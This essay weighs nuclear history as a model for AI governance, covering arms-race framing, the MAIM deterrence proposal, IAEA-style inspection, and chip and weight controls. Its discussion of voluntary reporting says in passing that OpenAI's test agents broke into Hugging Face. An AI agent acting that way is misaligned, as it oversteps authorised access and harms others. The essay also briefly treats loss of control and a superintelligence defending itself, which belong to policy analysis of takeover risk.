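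In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects to the comfort that the comparison provides. He observes that people tend to choose historical stories whose endings they can accept. The world managed the nuclear arms race, so calling AI another arms race implies that someone will manage AI too. People who invoke the Manhattan Project also tend to say less about Hiroshima.

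In a Financial Times column a day earlier, Tooze argued that the real difference is political economy. The American nuclear effort cost $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and although contractors profited, the state designed and directed it. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and its financing now depends on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential danger, people suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their market position. He also repeated a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

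Tooze is persuasive about who could stop and what they would lose by stopping. The claim about comfort is less convincing, since many people cite the bomb because it frightens them. One of them is the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), he searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons its makers gave for carrying on, and found them eerily close to those AI developers give today.

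One reason for building the bomb was a belief that it was inevitable. Oppenheimer said that people find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them". Another reason was fear of a German bomb. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned Britain that a bomb would probably kill so many civilians that the country might not want to use it, but they thought Germany might be building one and that the best reply was a matching threat. States also came to see the bomb as a sign of national status. And some people who understood the danger could not quite believe in it. Tallarita admits that he responded to AI in the same way. He read about the risks in 2015 and changed nothing important in his life.

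Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it. The history of the German bomb doesn't fit this conclusion well. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a rapid effort to build a bomb in June 1942, because his advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans were therefore racing a country that had already dropped out. The defence writer Michael Klare (2025) points out that the leaders at Los Alamos chose to speed up even after Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original motive. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left the project in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb to fear.

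The bomb's builders therefore had reasons that felt compelling but were partly wrong. Competition with China over AI is real, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build advanced models. But the bomb builders' mistake shows that a government should find out whether its rival is racing to build superintelligence before using that to justify doing the same. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American belief in such a race partly to technology leaders, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the policy groups around them.

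### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected China to respond before such a project could succeed, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

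Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states have a strong reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival might use sole control of it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and harm everyone. They could spy on the project, bribe an insider to spoil a training run, hack a data centre's power or cooling systems, or, as a last resort, bomb it. A state that expects this response has little to gain from the attempt, so it and its rivals all hold back. The three writers thought this already roughly described the position of the leading AI powers.

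Nuclear deterrence depends on each side recognising the act it has threatened to punish. In 1949, American aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute article predicts that the first superintelligence will give no such signal. It says that DeepSeek's efficient models surprised the United States, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had in 1957, and that people may recognise a superintelligence only gradually.

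Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered objections of this kind later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line or perfect information, and that big AI projects are hard to hide from foreign spies. States could also watch for an earlier sign, such as AI taking over most of the research that produces new AI. This answer is reasonable for a project that fills enormous data centres, but weaker if the decisive step is a better algorithm. The earlier sign is also hard to identify, because at companies that already use AI throughout their research, there is no obvious point at which it has taken over.

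The damage is also much less certain than in a nuclear war. Suppose success is worth V to a state, the state would lose C if sabotaged, and sabotage works with probability p. The attempt has a positive expected value if (1 − p)V is greater than pC, so deterrence requires p to be above V/(V + C). Nuclear retaliation can destroy a country, and if C is 100 times V, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. A state whose data centre is wrecked loses money and time, while the prize might be world dominance. If V is ten times C, sabotage has to work about 91% of the time to deter, and the state can keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

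Iran's nuclear programme is probably a closer precedent for AI than the Cold War. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer virus wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. This delayed the programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and carried on, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the site. Delaying AI could still be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate, but a state would have to be ready to attack repeatedly.

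Timing makes this more dangerous. A country with missile submarines can wait out a doubtful warning because it could still retaliate after being hit. Under MAIM, a country has to attack before its rival succeeds, since a working superintelligence might be able to defend itself. A government unsure how far its rival has got will be tempted to strike early, even though training takes months and a missile's flight takes only half an hour. The Modern War Institute article adds that tampering with a superintelligent system could damage whatever keeps it aligned. A covert attack on a nearly finished model might cause the loss of control that the attacker was trying to prevent.

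## An IAEA for AI: inspection, uranium and computer chips

Inspection lets governments find out what a rival is building without resorting to espionage or military force. The IAEA has done this for nuclear technology since 1957. Since 2023, politicians, scientists and the heads of AI companies have repeatedly called for a similar agency for AI.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised by treaty not to acquire them. Each must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declaration. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the agency looks for material going missing. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the paperwork. The operators of a site list all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and exact location, and the agency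 works out whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 84 kg, 6 kg are missing. The agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a country to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which as solid metal would make a ball about 9 cm across.

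Bookkeeping is not precise enough at the largest plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and swabs that pick up microscopic traces of material. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what the agency learns from sources such as the press or other governments.

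Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it.

The agency cannot punish anyone. If its 35-country board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

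### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first plan for nuclear control was far more ambitious than the IAEA. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while sharing the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, as Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* recounts. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country would be able to veto punishment for violations.

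The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. The research that Hatz reviewed also attributes the plan's failure to excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. One of those works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

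The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required much less. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, though they promised to pursue disarmament. The other members agreed not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances and cost. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a comparable agreement until those powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be.

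An AI treaty modelled on this bargain would also miss much of the danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the number of countries with nuclear weapons. If the main worry is that a leading developer loses control of its own system, stopping other countries from building similar systems would leave the riskiest projects running.

### The calls for an AI agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA", as quoted by Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute. They wanted an international authority to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also cited the IAEA's creation as a precedent before the US Senate, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* In 2025 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google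 DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis called for an international institution and cited the IAEA as a guide, AI Frontiers reports.

Calls for AI oversight grew louder in the autumn of 2026. A candidate for UN secretary-general wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In October, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee advanced AI, with independent evaluations and the isolation of advanced models from the internet (Antonelli, *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada*, 2026).

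AI companies also asked for cooperation, though not always for an agency. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among those who briefed the Security Council in September. They called for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In late November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Someone would still have to check that the companies kept such an agreement.

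### Eight kilograms and one terabyte

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium cannot be in two places at once. If somebody takes 8 kg, the plant has 8 kg less.

Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied while the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The closing stock doesn't change, so the material unaccounted for is zero, however many copies exist.

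Chemical weapons inspectors can begin a surprise inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. In that time, the same connection could send out 54 copies of the model. Often nobody needs to steal a model, because its developer has already published the weights, which inspectors cannot recall. The French company Mistral did this in October 2026 with Large 4, a model of this size.

For this reason, weights can't be safeguarded the way plutonium is, but whatever a developer needs to produce them might still be.

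### The critics' objections

The critics have separate complaints, and some have aged better than others. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only once they agree on what the threat is. He also argued that AI is too intangible to safeguard like nuclear material, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*

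The intangibility argument is right about weights, but the argument about consensus is weaker than it was in 2023. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI might do catastrophic damage, on its own or through misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Twenty-two countries adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. However, the panel's warning is not a detailed account of how a disaster would happen, 22 countries are a small minority, and the American president was not persuaded.

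*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) makes a different complaint, that comparing AI with nuclear war distorts the debate about regulation by drawing attention away from harms AI already does to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. Afina and Lewis preferred something like the American drug regulator for individual products, and an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI that broadly fits the second description. That panel issued the June warning, so it is possible to take catastrophe seriously without borrowing from the nuclear field. Afina and Lewis could still be right that an inspectorate for the most advanced models would do little for someone refused a loan by a faulty algorithm.

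Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, start from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear materials for energy and withhold them from countries that want weapons. This works only because outsiders cannot easily get the materials elsewhere, and they see no equivalent in AI. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, telling Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

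Even a perfect inspectorate would need governments to act on what it found. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examined what happened when states were suspected of cheating. After whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA inspected it and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016 and gave inspectors extensive access, but the United States left it two years later. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

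Wasil's other two cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

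This is the most serious of the four objections, because the United States and China lead in AI and both have a veto. The IAEA was also never meant to restrain the strongest nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require its five nuclear-armed members to accept safeguards, and they have opened only selected civilian sites to inspectors. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading AI countries from the start.

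Wasil still sees a use for agreements, which could help even if they eventually collapsed. He thinks they might last 10, 30 or 50 years, and wants that time used for research on controlling advanced AI, perhaps in a joint international laboratory.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

The best reply to the argument about intangibility is to control the chips instead of the software. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The accounting equation also applies to chips, since a chip moved from one data centre to another is missing from the first.

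Inspection looks promising for training. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. With cooling and other equipment, they might draw 45 megawatts, as much as a small city, which is difficult to hide. Inspectors could also check a declared list of chips by sampling it. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, checking 300 entries at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

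In *Nuclear arms control verification and lessons for AI treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined how inspectors had verified several kinds of nuclear agreement. He concluded that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if the checks focused on hardware and governments prepared well ahead. Governments would need ways to check what chips had been doing without exposing company secrets, and a basic inspection system, even one with gaps, that they could quickly expand when political support arrived.

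Arms control between the superpowers is a better precedent than the IAEA. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Each side could check on the other directly instead of relying on a council whose members had vetoes, and could leave the treaty if it found cheating. Missiles were easier to check than chips in one respect, because inspectors could measure a missile, while a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

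Girish Sastry and colleagues, who in 2024 made a detailed case for governing computing power, also set out where the comparison with uranium fails. Hatz reports two of the limits they identify. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to releasing a trained model's weights. The second limit is severe because running a released model takes far less hardware than training it. Training the model in the example takes 32,000 chips for three months, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter can fit in the memory of a single server with eight of the latest chips. Chip controls can therefore restrict who trains the largest models, but they do little to restrict who runs one after its release.

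The treaty would also have to keep lowering its threshold. The significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kg because the physics of a bomb has not changed. But if better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today will take 8,000 in two years. Each time the threshold fell, more companies and universities would come under inspection.

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that control of chips will last. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China, and expect Chinese companies eventually to match the foreign suppliers. They also argue that if cheaper open models are good enough for most commercial and military purposes, fewer states will need huge stocks of controlled chips. These are good reasons to expect leaks, but the smuggling is mainly evidence about export controls that China opposes. China would have less reason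 to help smugglers if it had signed a treaty, though the treaty would do nothing about models already published.

### Which IAEA methods transfer

Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each, without arguing over whether AI needs an agency. For each equivalent, she asks how hard it would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

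She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments.

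Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Countries already send the IAEA extra trade data that their agreements do not require, and AI companies already publish reports on their models' abilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add incidents, outside audits and specific results from attempts to make the models misbehave. But a company can leave out whatever embarrasses it. August (2026) notes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's internal teams saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that its test agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. August, who audits AI systems, wants laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents and let auditors into testing environments.

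Krawec gives the lowest rating to the tool closest to nuclear safeguards, a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, down to its memory and cooling systems. The rating is low mainly because no international body has the power to demand such an inventory, rather than because of technical difficulty. The ratings therefore show what people can do without an international agency. That is useful, but it is a poor guide to which tools would work best if governments created one. Krawec says the IAEA's strength comes from comparing its sources with one another, so researchers could learn far less from a public database if they had no inventories or inspection results to compare it with.

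### Whether the analogy needs close similarity

Hatz's 2025 review defends learning from nuclear history more broadly. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work, followed up references, and kept 43 works that focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded work that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and work that made no recommendations for AI. The 43 works fall into four areas: the early development of powerful technologies, international security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

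Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies are not very similar. It provides concepts, as when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted nuclear deterrence into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's failure. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international authority. Emery-Xu and colleagues, one of the groups in the review, draw on that history to argue that AI may need solutions of similar scope.

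This answers a critic who says that the differences make the comparison worthless. It doesn't justify the plan to copy the IAEA, and Hatz treats the case against direct copying as one of the lessons. Nor does it answer Horowitz and Kahn's complaint that an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work, or Afina and Lewis's worry about distorted priorities. Both objections concern the analogy's effect on policy, which a review of scholars' arguments cannot measure. Hatz's selection criteria also favour the analogy somewhat, since a writer who saw no lessons in nuclear history was unlikely to meet them.

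Hatz grants that these uses require some similarity between AI and nuclear technology, but a warning requires more than a concept does. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if China would react to an American-designed scheme roughly as the Soviet Union did. That is plausible, because the lesson depends on how governments treat a rival's head start and has little to do with uranium. The IAEA's accounting methods do depend on the material, so they transfer much better to chips than to model weights.
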